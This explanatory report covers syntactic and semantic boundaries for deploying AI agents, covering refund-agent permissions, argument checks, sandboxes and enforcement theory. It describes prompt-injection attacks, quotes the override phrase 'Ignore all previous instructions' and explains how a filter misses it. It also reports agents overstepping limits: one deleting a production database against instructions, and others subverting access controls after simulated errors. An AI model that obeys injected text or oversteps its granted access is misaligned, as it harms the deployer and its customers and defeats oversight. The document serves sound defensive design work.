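# Syntactic and Semantic Boundaries for the Scope of AI Deployment

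## How an AI system's deployment is limited

The deployment scope of an AI system is the set of situations and actions for which a deployer permits its use. The deployer is whoever puts the system to work, such as a shop, a hospital or a software team, and is often not the organisation that trained the model. Deployers can set syntactic boundaries, which limit a system by form, such as which tools it may call, which inputs it accepts, and which files and network hosts it can reach. They can also set semantic boundaries, which limit it by meaning, such as what kind of task it does or how risky its actions may be. A fixed program can check a syntactic boundary, but a semantic boundary requires a person or a model to judge an action's purpose or consequences.

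Such limits matter most for agents. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) defines these as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act autonomously towards goals that a user sets. Current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. A person still has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund, but an agent with access to the payment system may already have sent the money.

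### Why deployers restrict scope

Training cannot cover every situation that an agent will meet, so developers reinforce good behaviour in selected situations and hope that it carries over to the rest. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats this generalisation as a central challenge in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. The paper is more pessimistic about agents than about chatbots. It interprets the evidence as showing that training a bare language model with established methods does not change the corresponding agent's behaviour in the way developers want.

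A deployer who doubts that a system's good behaviour will carry over to new situations can, without better training, restrict it to situations in which someone has judged its behaviour acceptable. This approach is familiar in engineering. In *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), panelists at an automotive congress recommend deciding early which road classes, weather, speeds and traffic a vehicle may operate in, because well-bounded systems are generally easier to validate. This claim comes from practitioners' experience rather than measurement, but it makes sense because testers can work through every condition only when the list is short.

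*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework, apparently NVIDIA's, which similarly argues that an AI model's hazards become more predictable when the developer restricts the types of input, the use of tools and the length of unsupervised tasks. The evaluation gave the framework 10% for its plans to develop assurance processes, because it described ways of constraining a system but no credible plans for going further. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that constraining what a system can do, and which permissions it holds, will lower the risk and severity of harm if people lose control of it, all else being equal. It also rules out a few uses, including direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

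These limits make an AI system less useful. Reid and colleagues note that an agent with a locked-down scope is far less general than the assistants people expect, and they recommend the approach for straightforward tasks that need slightly more flexibility than an ordinary algorithm offers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a document on how its models should behave, says that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and don't depend on anyone's good sense. It adds that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation" and can do harm when someone follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their goal. Anthropic is writing about rules for the model itself, but the same advantages and problems apply to a deployer's limits.

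Google Cloud distinguishes between an agent's agency, meaning the power it holds, and its scope in a narrower sense, meaning where it may use that power. A deployer can limit either one. For example, whether an agent can pay refunds is a separate decision from whose orders it can refund.

### A shop's refund agent

Take a shop that lets an agent answer customers who want their money back. The agent has three tools:

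- `look_up_order(order_id)` returns the shop's record of an order.
- `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` sends money back to the customer, up to $200.
- `send_email(address on file, body)` writes to the customer. The shop's software takes the address from the order record, and the model writes only the body.

The shop also gives the agent a written rule: refund only goods that arrived damaged, reported within 30 days.

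OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, includes issuing refunds for a lost order among its everyday examples of a tool. Reid and colleagues list refund disputes among the jobs that suit a narrow agent, and add that a growing share of the customers in these disputes are AI agents acting for a consumer.

Some parts of this set-up are easier for a program to check than others. Checking the $200 ceiling only requires comparing two numbers, and the thirty-day limit is nearly as easy to check if the shop keeps delivery dates. Damage is harder to check because the order record shows only what the shop sent and when. The evidence about the state of the goods on arrival is the customer's word, perhaps with a photograph, and a person or a system has to decide whether to believe it.

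### The path of one action

Suppose a customer writes that the $60 lamp on order 4417 arrived with a cracked shade.

1. The shop's software starts from the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model. It holds the refund rule and descriptions of the three tools.
2. The software adds the customer's message. Instructions and message now sit in one stretch of text, and current language models, as Díaz and colleagues point out, do not rigorously separate the deployer's words from outside material.
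3. The model produces output. This may be a reply to the customer, or it may be a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it is `look_up_order(4417)`.
4. The surrounding software reads the request and either runs the function or refuses. The tool call does nothing by itself. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."
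5. The software adds the order record to the text and sends the whole back to the model, which may now output `issue_refund(4417, 60)`. The round trip repeats until the model stops asking for tools, usually because it has written a final answer.
6. The world changes when the software runs the refund: the payment system moves $60, and later an email goes out.

So the agent affects the shop's money and customers only through step 4. A reference monitor, a component outside the model, can check every relevant action at that step before it takes effect. A message that misleads the model does not change this check. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue that the system should treat the model as an untrusted generator of code and validate its output before executing anything.

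However, the deployer cannot always check a tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the deployer's software usually receives notice of a call only after it has finished. A deployer that wants to vet each web search beforehand would have to supply its own search tool.

### Where a limit can stand

The earliest place to limit an agent is its input. A deployer can restrict who may write to the agent and in what form, or can screen the messages. Screening can use a classifier, which is a model that sorts text or actions into categories such as "attack" and "harmless". Díaz and colleagues describe small classifiers that detect instruction-like language where only data should be. Checking messages against a list of forbidden phrases takes less computation.

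Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, published sample code for a refund agent with a screen that matches text against a list of fixed strings. Their example of an attack begins "Ignore all previous instructions", claims that a $149 order arrived damaged and demands $10,000. The screen would miss this attack because its list contains "ignore previous instructions", without the "all", and "10,000.00" rather than "$10,000". The payout would normally still fail, because a second check refuses any update to the orders table whose text lacks the figure 149.00. The example supports having limits at more than one point and shows how literal a check on form can be.

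The attack is a prompt injection, which is text the model reads that redirects it from its user's task or, when the user is the attacker, from the deployer's. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish direct injection, which the attacker types in, from indirect injection, which the attacker plants in a web page, email or document that the agent will later retrieve. The refund agent is vulnerable to both. A gift note saved with an order could carry an indirect injection, since `look_up_order` might return the note with the rest of the order.

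A deployer can also put limits in the system prompt, as the shop does with its refund rule, but the model may not apply them. Saboo and Dong call system prompts soft constraints that injection can bypass and that may work differently after a model update. In their view, telling the agent never to refund more than the order total does not solve the problem.

The deployer can also limit the system's tools with an allowlist, which is a list of permitted items. The software refuses anything not on the list. With only three tools on its list, the refund agent cannot change a price or delete an account, whatever is said in the conversation. The deployer can narrow each tool as well. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* distinguishes a tool's arguments, which the model sets, from its context, which the developer sets in ordinary code. In `send_email`, the developer's code sets the recipient,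 so an injected instruction cannot make the model send the order details to a stranger. OpenAI recommends going further where possible. If the software already knows which order the customer has open, the refund function should not take an order number from the model.

The software can inspect a tool call before executing it. Díaz and colleagues describe a policy engine, a program outside the model that allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. In their example, it blocks purchases over $500 and requires confirmation for those between $100 and $500. The request for confirmation is a permission prompt, which pauses the system until a person approves or refuses. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides on coding agents, treats "what can it touch" and "when must it ask" as separate settings and warns against clicking through prompts without reading them.

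A model may be able to try again after a check refuses its call. In Google's sample code, the check returns an error message to the model and the loop continues. The model can then try other arguments, so the check has to withstand repeated attempts.

Other limits apply while the function runs. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or the network limits what a process can read, write and contact. The shop's agent has little need of one for its three fixed functions. Saboo and Dong's version needs one because it writes small Python programs to calculate deductions. They run these programs with no network connection, a memory cap and a five-second time limit. The permissions of the account a tool uses also limit what it can do. Google observes that if the agent's account has read-only access to the order database, the tool cannot write to it, whatever the model outputs.

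Once an AI system's action has taken effect, the deployer can only look for errors and try to repair them. Logs of inputs, tool calls and results let the shop find a bad refund and perhaps recover the money, but the shop can't undo an email's disclosure of private information.

Finally, suppose the lamp arrived intact, but the customer falsely says otherwise to get $60. `issue_refund(4417, 60)` names a permitted tool, the order exists, and the amount is below the ceiling, so the software issues the refund. Díaz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent reads a document and then sends an email. The email may be the summary the user wanted or a leak of confidential data, and it is hard to tell which with a simple static rule. A boundary's envelope is everything it lets through, safe or not, and the shop's envelope includes the refund for this false claim.

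Two questions therefore apply to any limit, wherever it is on the path. The first is how much judgment about meaning the limit still requires, who supplies that judgment, and when. The second is what can go wrong within the limit even when it works exactly as designed.

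## What makes a boundary syntactic or semantic

Every boundary needs a membership test, a way to tell whether an input or action falls inside it. The kind of boundary depends on what the test must examine. A syntactic boundary is one whose test a fixed program can compute from the form of an input or action, such as a name, type, path, address or number. Dates and totals in the shop's records also count as form, because a program compares them in the same way. A semantic boundary is one whose test depends on what the input or action means: its purpose, its consequences, or whether someone wanted it. "Refund only goods that arrived damaged" is semantic because the tool call is identical for an honest claim and a false one. Applying this rule requires a semantic judgment, a decision about meaning that checking form can't settle.

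Better records, such as a courier's photograph at the door, would reduce the need for judgment about damage but not remove it, because the word "damaged" does not settle every case. If a lamp works perfectly but has a scratch under its base, the shop must still decide whether it wants to pay for the scratch, even with a photograph of it.

### What the test can see

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, study agents that acquire new memories, tools and helpers after a user has given them permission to act. They ask when the old permission still holds. An action has to satisfy three groups of conditions, which differ in what a monitor needs in order to check them:

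- The action alone. The monitor checks whether the request stays within the permitted resources and types of effect. For the refund agent, this covers the name of the tool and the $200 ceiling.
- The action and the monitor's view of history and state. Zhang and Zhang include here whether every change to the agent since the user gave permission was of an approved kind. The shop's thirty-day limit belongs here, and so would a ban on refunding the same order twice.
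- A judge of goals. Someone or something has to decide whether the action still serves the goal that the user authorised and fits the current phase of the task. A refund for an intact lamp fails here even if it passes everything else.

A program can check the action and the records, so conditions on either are syntactic. Conditions on goals are semantic.

The grouping does not cleanly separate the action from the records. Zhang and Zhang describe the first group as decidable from the action alone, but they include tests of whether the user has revoked the permission and whether the agent has used up its budget of actions. A tool call contains neither fact, so the monitor has to keep a counter and a record of revocations.

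Checks that read the records can cover a good deal of a written policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests small checking programs on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems. Before a tool call changes anything, the program reads the airline's database and compares the call with an encoded policy rule, without calling a model. It may check whether a reservation can be cancelled, or whether a baggage change fits the passenger's cabin and membership allowance. The checks prevented a meaningful share of the failures in which an agent silently left the database in a wrong state, and the gain recurred on a separate set of runs. A company rule written in prose for staff can therefore be syntactic, provided that the check can read the database table it needs.

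Such a check is only as reliable as its information about the system. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which an agent acquires a network tool without the monitor being notified. The monitor correctly applies its rule to outdated information and permits the agent to run a local test, whose output then goes to an outside server.

Zhang and Zhang assume that the judge of goals rejects every action outside the user's goal, though it may also reject some actions within that goal. They leave building such a judge as an open problem. Their proof that an agent's effects stay under a ceiling set by the user does not depend on the judge.

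### Strict wording and hard enforcement

The shop could put its $200 ceiling in the payment software or in the system prompt. The boundary is syntactic in both places because a program could test the condition, but only the payment software enforces the limit. When people call a limit "hard", they often confuse whether it can be tested with whether it is enforced.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) separates syntactic from semantic boundaries along two axes. The first is how a policy is defined, which ranges from strict to fuzzy. Strict policies are often written in a formal language, while fuzzy ones, such as "prevent sycophancy" (a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user), are written in ordinary prose. The second is the mechanism, which ranges from hard to soft. Hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees, while soft ones rely on a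 machine-learning model and may fail.

She divides the space between these axes into regions, saying there are five but describing only four. Two are desirable: strict policies with deterministic enforcement, and fuzzy policies with stochastic enforcement where no firmer enforcement exists. In a semi-stochastic region, software splits a complex instruction into small pieces and checks the model's work on each, repeating it if necessary. She warns against the region she names "Pretty Please", where the rule is concrete and a hard mechanism exists, but the deployer merely asks the model to comply.

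Baracaldo's main case is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes. Her source is a blog post about the coding service Replit rather than a first-hand account, so the details deserve some caution, but the structure of the failure is clear enough. "Make no changes to this database" is about as syntactic as a rule can be, since the database software can block every write from the agent's account, but according to Baracaldo the rule was stated only in a prompt.

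Such failures can happen without an attacker. Baracaldo cites an experiment in which Jha and colleagues exposed agents to simulated errors such as a missing file, and 64.7% of the affected runs led to dangerous actions, including subverting access controls. She also cites FragFuse, an attack that hides a forbidden instruction in pieces in an agent's memory. It broke every model-based access control its developers tested. She advises using prompts to guide the model and putting concrete rules in code.

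Baracaldo's axes are close to the distinction between syntactic and semantic boundaries but do not match it. She gives "Remove SSN and names" as a concrete policy that pattern matching can enforce. Pattern matching works for US social security numbers, which have nine digits in a fixed layout. It works much less well for names, because "Rose" may be a customer or a flower, and the letters are the same in both cases. A precisely worded rule may also be semantic because it refers to something the program has no access to. For example, "refund only if the shade is cracked" is semantic for a shop that can't see the shade.

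Her other axis also combines whether an agent can get around a check with whether the check gives the right answer. A check can be impossible to get around and still give the wrong answer. *Sapien* (2026), a system for enforcing policies on agents, handles the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice" partly with ordinary code, which permits the agent to read that file and send one email to Alice's address. Whether the email is a faithful summary is a semantic question, so the code puts it to a language model as a yes-or-no question and shows that model only the file and the draft. The agent can't get around this check, but the answer is soft because an injected instruction in the file might lead the model to answer yes wrongly. The email could then be a bad summary, but it would still go only to Alice.

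### Allowlists and denylists

Deployers sometimes treat "syntactic" as another word for "on an allowlist". The two are independent. An allowlist has an opposite, the denylist, which permits whatever is not on it, and either can use form or meaning:

| | Allowlist | Denylist |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The agent may call only its three tools | The software rejects messages that contain a listed phrase |
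| Semantic | The agent may handle only complaints about damaged goods | The agent may not pay claims that are false |

The choice between the two lists determines what happens in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the shop's software team installs a new `change_price` tool and forgets to update the agent's list. An allowlist keeps the agent from using the tool until someone adds it, while an existing denylist lets the agent use it at once.

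This default makes an allowlist the more cautious option, but it doesn't make the items on the list harmless. Someone at the shop judged that an agent could safely be given `issue_refund`. The program only compares names and doesn't reassess that judgment, so a mistake in it affects every later call.

### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes the answer in advance. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", requires someone to judge each case. Syntactic boundaries resemble rules and semantic ones resemble standards, though the comparison is imperfect.

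In a 1958 article on law and morals, H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra, and argued that a judge has to decide the doubtful cases on some basis other than the word itself. So even a legal rule can need semantic judgment, because a person reads it.

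A program has no penumbra of doubtful cases. A barrier that stops anything wider than 1.5 metres either stops or admits every object that approaches, including an ambulance, which it stops, and a motorcycle, which it admits. A judge who meets a doubtful case notices the doubt, but the barrier applies the same test even to a case that nobody considered.

Frederick Schauer described this mismatch in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule generalises about what usually serves some purpose, so it can be over-inclusive, blocking harmless cases, and under-inclusive, allowing harmful ones. For example, a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent annoyance turns away quiet dogs but still admits loud people. The shop's ceiling is over-inclusive because it blocks a $240 refund for a table that arrived broken, and under-inclusive because it allows the false $60 claim for the lamp.

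Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work each time someone applies it, so rules tend to be more efficient for conduct that recurs often. The same reasoning applies to a shop that handles thousands of similar refunds. Courts usually judge an action after it has happened, but a deployer can also apply a standard after the agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect. For example, a reviewer who approves each refund applies a standard in time to stop the payment.

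### What Rice's theorem and Schneider's result imply

Some writers on agent security use Rice's 1953 theorem to argue that programs cannot check semantic limits at all. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The word "semantic" has a different sense for deployment boundaries than for programs. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) follows the usual definition, in which a semantic property of a program concerns its behaviour. "This program never deletes a file" is semantic in that sense. As a deployment boundary, however, a ban on file deletion is syntactic, because a monitor can recognise the delete operation by its name when the program requests it.

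Mixing the two senses leads to claims that are too strong. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) lists "This agent stays within its refund limit" among the properties that Rice's theorem makes undecidable. This is right if the task is to read an arbitrary program and certify everything it will ever do. But the shop only has to compare the amount of each refund request with the limit when the request arrives. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) extends the claim to monitors and holds that none can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. That may be true if the monitor has to predict the action, but a gate between the agent and its tools can check the action itself before it runs.

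In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs and must keep out any that would "open the safe". One program searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. The gatekeeper can eventually catch every program that opens the safe by running programs and watching them, but no procedure can confirm every program that never will.

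This gives allowlists and denylists of programs different limits. For a simple prohibition, a checkable list of forbidden programs can be complete, meaning that every violator is eventually found. But a checkable list of permitted programs that contains no unsafe ones always omits some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that searches for its own safety certificate and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable list can never certify this program, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe but missing from the list. He adds that a gatekeeper can use an incomplete list if it contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. The shop's list of three tools is an attempt at this.

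A time limit makes such questions decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, on some programs, do about as much work as running the program for the full time allowed. For a refund agent that writes its own Python programs, this favours Saboo and Dong's time-limited sandbox over trying to prove each program harmless beforehand. The results describe the worst case. The problem rarely arose in his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, and he does not claim that it causes deployed agents to fail.

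In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considers a monitor that only watches a system's steps and halts the system when the next step would break the policy. He concludes that it can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates a safety property, there is a number *n* such that no continuation of the run's first *n* steps could satisfy the property, so the monitor can identify the violation at a definite step.

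One of his examples forbids a system from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that permits sending, and the first file read moves it to a state that blocks it. Two identical send requests can thus get different answers, but the check is still entirely mechanical and requires storing only whether a file has been read.

Other policies fall outside this class. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which applies Schneider's approach to agents' tool calls, gives the example "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." No gate can enforce this policy by blocking payments, because at any given moment the confirmation may still be on its way. Adding a deadline turns such a requirement into a safety property, but Schneider observes that a monitor can't stop the clock. Basin and colleagues (2012) later extended the theory to distinguish steps that a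 monitor can prevent from steps that it can only observe. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected the earlier account of which policies monitors can enforce.

Information flow is also outside the class. Whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor sees only the email the agent wrote. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead, such as blocking all emails after the agent reads the file. A stricter policy also blocks harmless emails, and in the extreme case permits nothing.

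Neither result helps decide whether the lamp was cracked. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) reasonably separates whether a request passes through a controlled gate, which a program can decide, from whether the request's content is correct. It then uses Rice's theorem to call judgments of correctness undecidable. But Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and a customer's claim about a lamp isn't a program. The shop lacks evidence and a settled meaning for "damaged", and it would still lack both if an algorithm could answer every question about programs.

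### Hard cases

A keyword filter is a syntactic boundary because it only compares strings, though it looks semantic when its purpose is to keep out attacks or hate speech. Baracaldo also separates the test from the purpose. She pairs a list of forbidden words with the aim "Prevent hateful speech", assigns the aim to a trained model, and suggests that deployers sometimes use both. The filter in Saboo and Dong's sample code missed an attack that differed from its list by one word. It compared the strings correctly, but the assumption that attacks would contain the listed strings was wrong.

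A frozen classifier is harder to classify as syntactic or semantic. Suppose the shop trains a model to score refund claims for signs of fraud, never updates it, and blocks every claim that scores 0.8 or more. The model is a fixed program that computes its answer from the claim's text and photograph, so the boundary "score below 0.8" literally meets the definition of syntactic. But the shop wants to enforce "no fraudulent claims", which is a semantic boundary. Ray distinguishes the two by treating a score with a threshold as an approximation of the true condition, with two error rates: the share of harmless cases it blocks (false positives) and the share of violations it lets through (false negatives).

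Suppose the classifier blocks 5% of honest claims and passes 10% of fraudulent ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, it rejects 45 honest claims and pays 10 fraudulent ones. Raising the threshold would block fewer honest claims but let more fraud through. Ray proves that for any fixed information there is a best possible trade-off between these errors, and that no combination of judges using the same information can beat it. Once a shop reaches that trade-off, it needs more information about its customers or their parcels to reduce both kinds of error.

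A frozen classifier always gives the same answer to the same claim, but its error rates still depend on which claims arrive. If customers learn which photographs get through, the same weights and threshold will miss more fraud. Ray also shows that error rates from a fixed sample may mislead once blocking changes what the agent proposes next, as happens when an agent receives an error message and tries again. The people who labelled the training examples made the semantic judgments, and the classifier extends those judgments to claims they never saw. Nobody can predict what this boundary will let through by reading it, as one could with a list of three tool names.

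A spending cap seems to be the clearest example of a syntactic limit, but the information needed to check it depends on how the cap is worded. A cap of $200 per call can be checked from the call alone. It also allows two $150 refunds for the same order, so the shop may prefer a cap per order or per day, which requires a running total. Ray models a daily cap with one counter for each recipient and day. If the agent has already sent a recipient *s* that day and proposes to send *v* more, the gate allows the transfer only when *s* + *v* is no more than the cap *c*. A clock outside the agent's control supplies the date.

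A cap per customer brings back some judgment, because the software counts accounts and one person can open three. Schneider warns of this problem with the ban on sending after reading a file, which works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the system can send a message. A program can apply the definition without fail, but someone who understands the system has to check that it matches the requirement.

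The last case is a coding agent that runs `git push origin main`, a command that uploads source code to another computer. This is routine if only the company's own programmers can read the destination, but the agent may have leaked the company's code if anyone can. The command is the same in both cases and doesn't contain the destination's address, since "origin" is a nickname for an address stored in a local settings file.

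Much of this becomes syntactic when the monitor has more information. A program can look up the address and query the host for who has access, so "Upload only where every reader is an employee" becomes a check on the records, like the shop's thirty-day limit. The program may still be unable to distinguish a leak from an intentional public release, because the two can have the same command, files and readers and differ only in whether someone at the company wanted the code released. Checking single actions also misses some leaks. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent may read a secret under one permission and send a message under another, and the two actions together can disclose the secret even though each was within its limits.

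### A dichotomy for conditions, a scale for boundaries

A condition is syntactic if the information available to the program settles whether it holds, and semantic otherwise. The same condition can therefore change category when the available information changes. The upload went from semantic to syntactic when the monitor gained access to the list of readers, although the action itself stayed the same. Classifying a limit as syntactic or semantic is incomplete without specifying what the check can see.

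Most practical boundaries combine several conditions, so they fall on a scale according to how much judgment they need while the agent is running. Ray gives the example of an email assistant that must never send personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A program can check the recipient, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the text contains personal information. The judge is needed only when the recipient is not on the list, so this boundary needs less judgment than one that requires every email to be appropriate. The refund agent's tool list needs no judgment while the agent is running, and the rule about damaged goods needs some for every claim.

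A boundary that needs no judgment at run time still took judgment to set. Somebody decided that $200 was a tolerable loss on a single mistake and that thirty days was long enough to notice a crack. If the shop starts selling $2,000 sofas, the payment software will still apply those numbers correctly, with no warning that they no longer make sense.

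## Limits on actions: tool allowlists, argument checks and sandboxes

A deployer can limit which tools an agent calls, which arguments it passes, and which files, network hosts and accounts each call can reach. The refund agent mostly needs checks on tool names and arguments, because each of its tools does one fixed thing. A coding agent that can run arbitrary commands also needs limits on the programs those commands start.

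### Filtering by tool name

The simplest check compares a tool's name with a list. GitLab, which hosts source code, has planned such a control for its agents. Under the plan, a project's owner sets each tool to always run, run only after a person approves, or never run. Tools set to never run are also hidden from the agent. A model can still output a name it wasn't given, so the software also has to refuse unlisted names when a call arrives.

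A name filter treats every call to the same tool alike. If `issue_refund` is on the list, the filter allows both a $6 refund and a $6,000 refund.

### Checking arguments

Developers usually give each tool a schema, which lists its arguments and their types. The schema for `issue_refund` might require a whole number for the order and a number for the amount. A program can then reject a call that omits the amount or gives a word instead of a number. The program would still accept a refund of $6,000, because 6,000 is a valid number.

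*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from authorising each call with its actual argument values. In one example, a payments agent reads an attacker's text and then asks to change the account that receives a merchant's payouts. The schema accepts the attacker's account number because it has the right type. To catch the change, a program has to compare the number with a list of accounts the merchant has verified.

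Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail. When he gave LangChain a prepared call that redirected payouts to an attacker, its ordinary code carried out the change in a simulated payment system. Developers can add the missing check themselves, so the finding applies to those who rely on the defaults.

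The gap probably matters most with cheaper models. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests of 27 models, an injected instruction presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. Models built for low cost attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the developers' flagship models. He gives no confidence interval for this comparison, and some flagship models also did badly.

### Building the refund agent's envelope

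Mellafe Zuvic wrote a program called ScopeGate to supply the missing check. It applies a series of tests to each call and refuses the call at the first failure. The shop could adapt them as follows:

1. Tool. The name must be one of the agent's three tools.
2. Permitted values. For a refund, the order must be on a list that the shop's software prepares from its own records: orders that belong to the signed-in customer, arrived in the last thirty days and have had no refund. For a lookup, the order only has to belong to the customer.
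3. Amount. The refund must be a finite number between zero and either $200 or the order's price, whichever is lower.
4. Repeats. The shop's software must attach a unique key to each refund, so that the payment system can recognise a second copy of the same request.
5. Everything else. The program refuses any call that has not passed the other tests, including one that causes an error in the checking program.

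For the customer with the $60 lamp, the envelope now contains lookups of that customer's orders, one refund of up to $60 on order 4417, and emails with any text to the address on file. The agent can refund at most min(*p*, 200) dollars on an eligible order with price *p*, so the shop can add these amounts over all eligible orders to calculate the most the agent could pay out. With 1,000 eligible orders at $60 each, the total is $60,000, even if the model makes the wrong decision every time. A daily cap would lower this maximum.

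ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls that Mellafe Zuvic prepared, and all 29 from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again. It allowed all ten harmless calls in one set of tests, but ten are too few to estimate how often it would block a legitimate refund. The prepared calls had exposed an error in an earlier version, which accepted a malformed amount because it checked only whether the amount exceeded the ceiling. The corrected version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

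The lists and ceilings have to come from outside the model. If the model could add an account to the verified list, an injection that changed the call could also change the list. Mellafe Zuvic applies this requirement even to policies written before the agent starts, which rules out policies that a model writes for each task.

### Pattern rules for shell commands

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, so one shell tool can let a coding agent use every program installed on a computer. Filtering by tool name does little to restrict the agent, because the name is the same for every command and the command itself is in the argument text.

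Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can write patterns for commands, in which an asterisk stands for any text. The pattern `ls *` matches `ls -la`, which lists files, but not `lsof`, a different program. Without the space, `ls*` matches both.

Before running a command, Claude Code checks for a matching deny rule, then a rule that requires it to ask for approval, then an allow rule. According to Anthropic, it applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. One of Anthropic's example configurations allows `git * main` and denies `git push *`. The command `git push origin main`, which uploads source code, matches both patterns, so Claude Code blocks it.

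Patterns check the text of a command, which may not show what the shell will do with it. Two commands that look different may do the same thing, and a command that begins with a permitted program may then run another. Slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns as "guardrails against accidents", not security.

CapScope, the system presented in *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), reduces this problem by splitting each compound command into its parts, and each part into a program and its arguments, before checking it. Every part must either begin with a permitted sequence or be an ordinary command for reading and navigating files. CapScope refuses command substitution, in which the shell runs one command to produce part of another. For file tools, it works out where a path leads before comparing it with the permitted folder, because a path can begin with that folder's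 name and end somewhere else.

CapScope also gives each agent its own permissions. One agent can run a project's tests while another edits the code, so an injected instruction in the test output reaches an agent that can't edit anything. Bouras and colleagues tested this on five Python repair tasks. The injected action took place in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the three alternatives. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 without it, so the tighter limits made them little or no less useful in these tests, though five tasks are a small sample of programming work.

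### Files, network destinations and credentials

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can check the command in a tool call before it runs, but can't see or control the processes that the command starts. NVIDIA therefore recommends limits in the operating system, which apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

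Claude Code has an optional sandbox of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user specifies which files and network domains commands may touch. The operating system enforces those limits on every shell command and on any process that the command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the two limits work:

- Files. A command can read and write in the folder where the agent is working, but it can't modify files outside that folder.
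- Network. A command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the requested domain with the permitted ones and asks the user about new domains.

NVIDIA considers three limits mandatory: the sandbox should block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the agent's workspace, and changes to configuration files, wherever they are. Configuration files need special protection because they may contain commands that the application later runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA says the agent should be unable to change these files even with the user's approval.

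Deployers can also limit credentials, the passwords and keys that give a program access to a service. NVIDIA recommends supplying credentials without sharing them with the agent. In the shop, the payment key can stay in the code behind `issue_refund`, so the model never sees it and can't include it in an email. The shop can also restrict what the key permits. The payments company Stripe offers such restricted keys. Mellafe Zuvic considers them valuable but too coarse to authorise individual transactions. A key that could issue refunds but not change payout accounts would stop the attack on the merchant's account even if every earlier check failed.

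A sandbox limits only the processes inside it. The University of Vermont explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the separate tool for reading files, which follows permission rules inside the program. According to Anthropic, external tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) also run outside the sandbox. A user can put all of these under the same limits by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

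In manual mode, Claude Code's permission rules make it ask before its file tools read or write outside the working folder. However, Anthropic notes that if the user approves a shell command, that command can write anywhere the user's account can. The sandbox closes this gap by restricting where shell commands can write.

### When the sandbox does not start

A sandbox that an administrator has configured may never run. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, GitLab runs agents inside Anthropic's sandbox software when it is installed and has the system privileges it needs. By default, if the sandbox can't start, the job runs without it, and the agent can contact any destination that its host computer can reach. The administrator's lists of permitted and blocked domains remain in the settings but have no effect.

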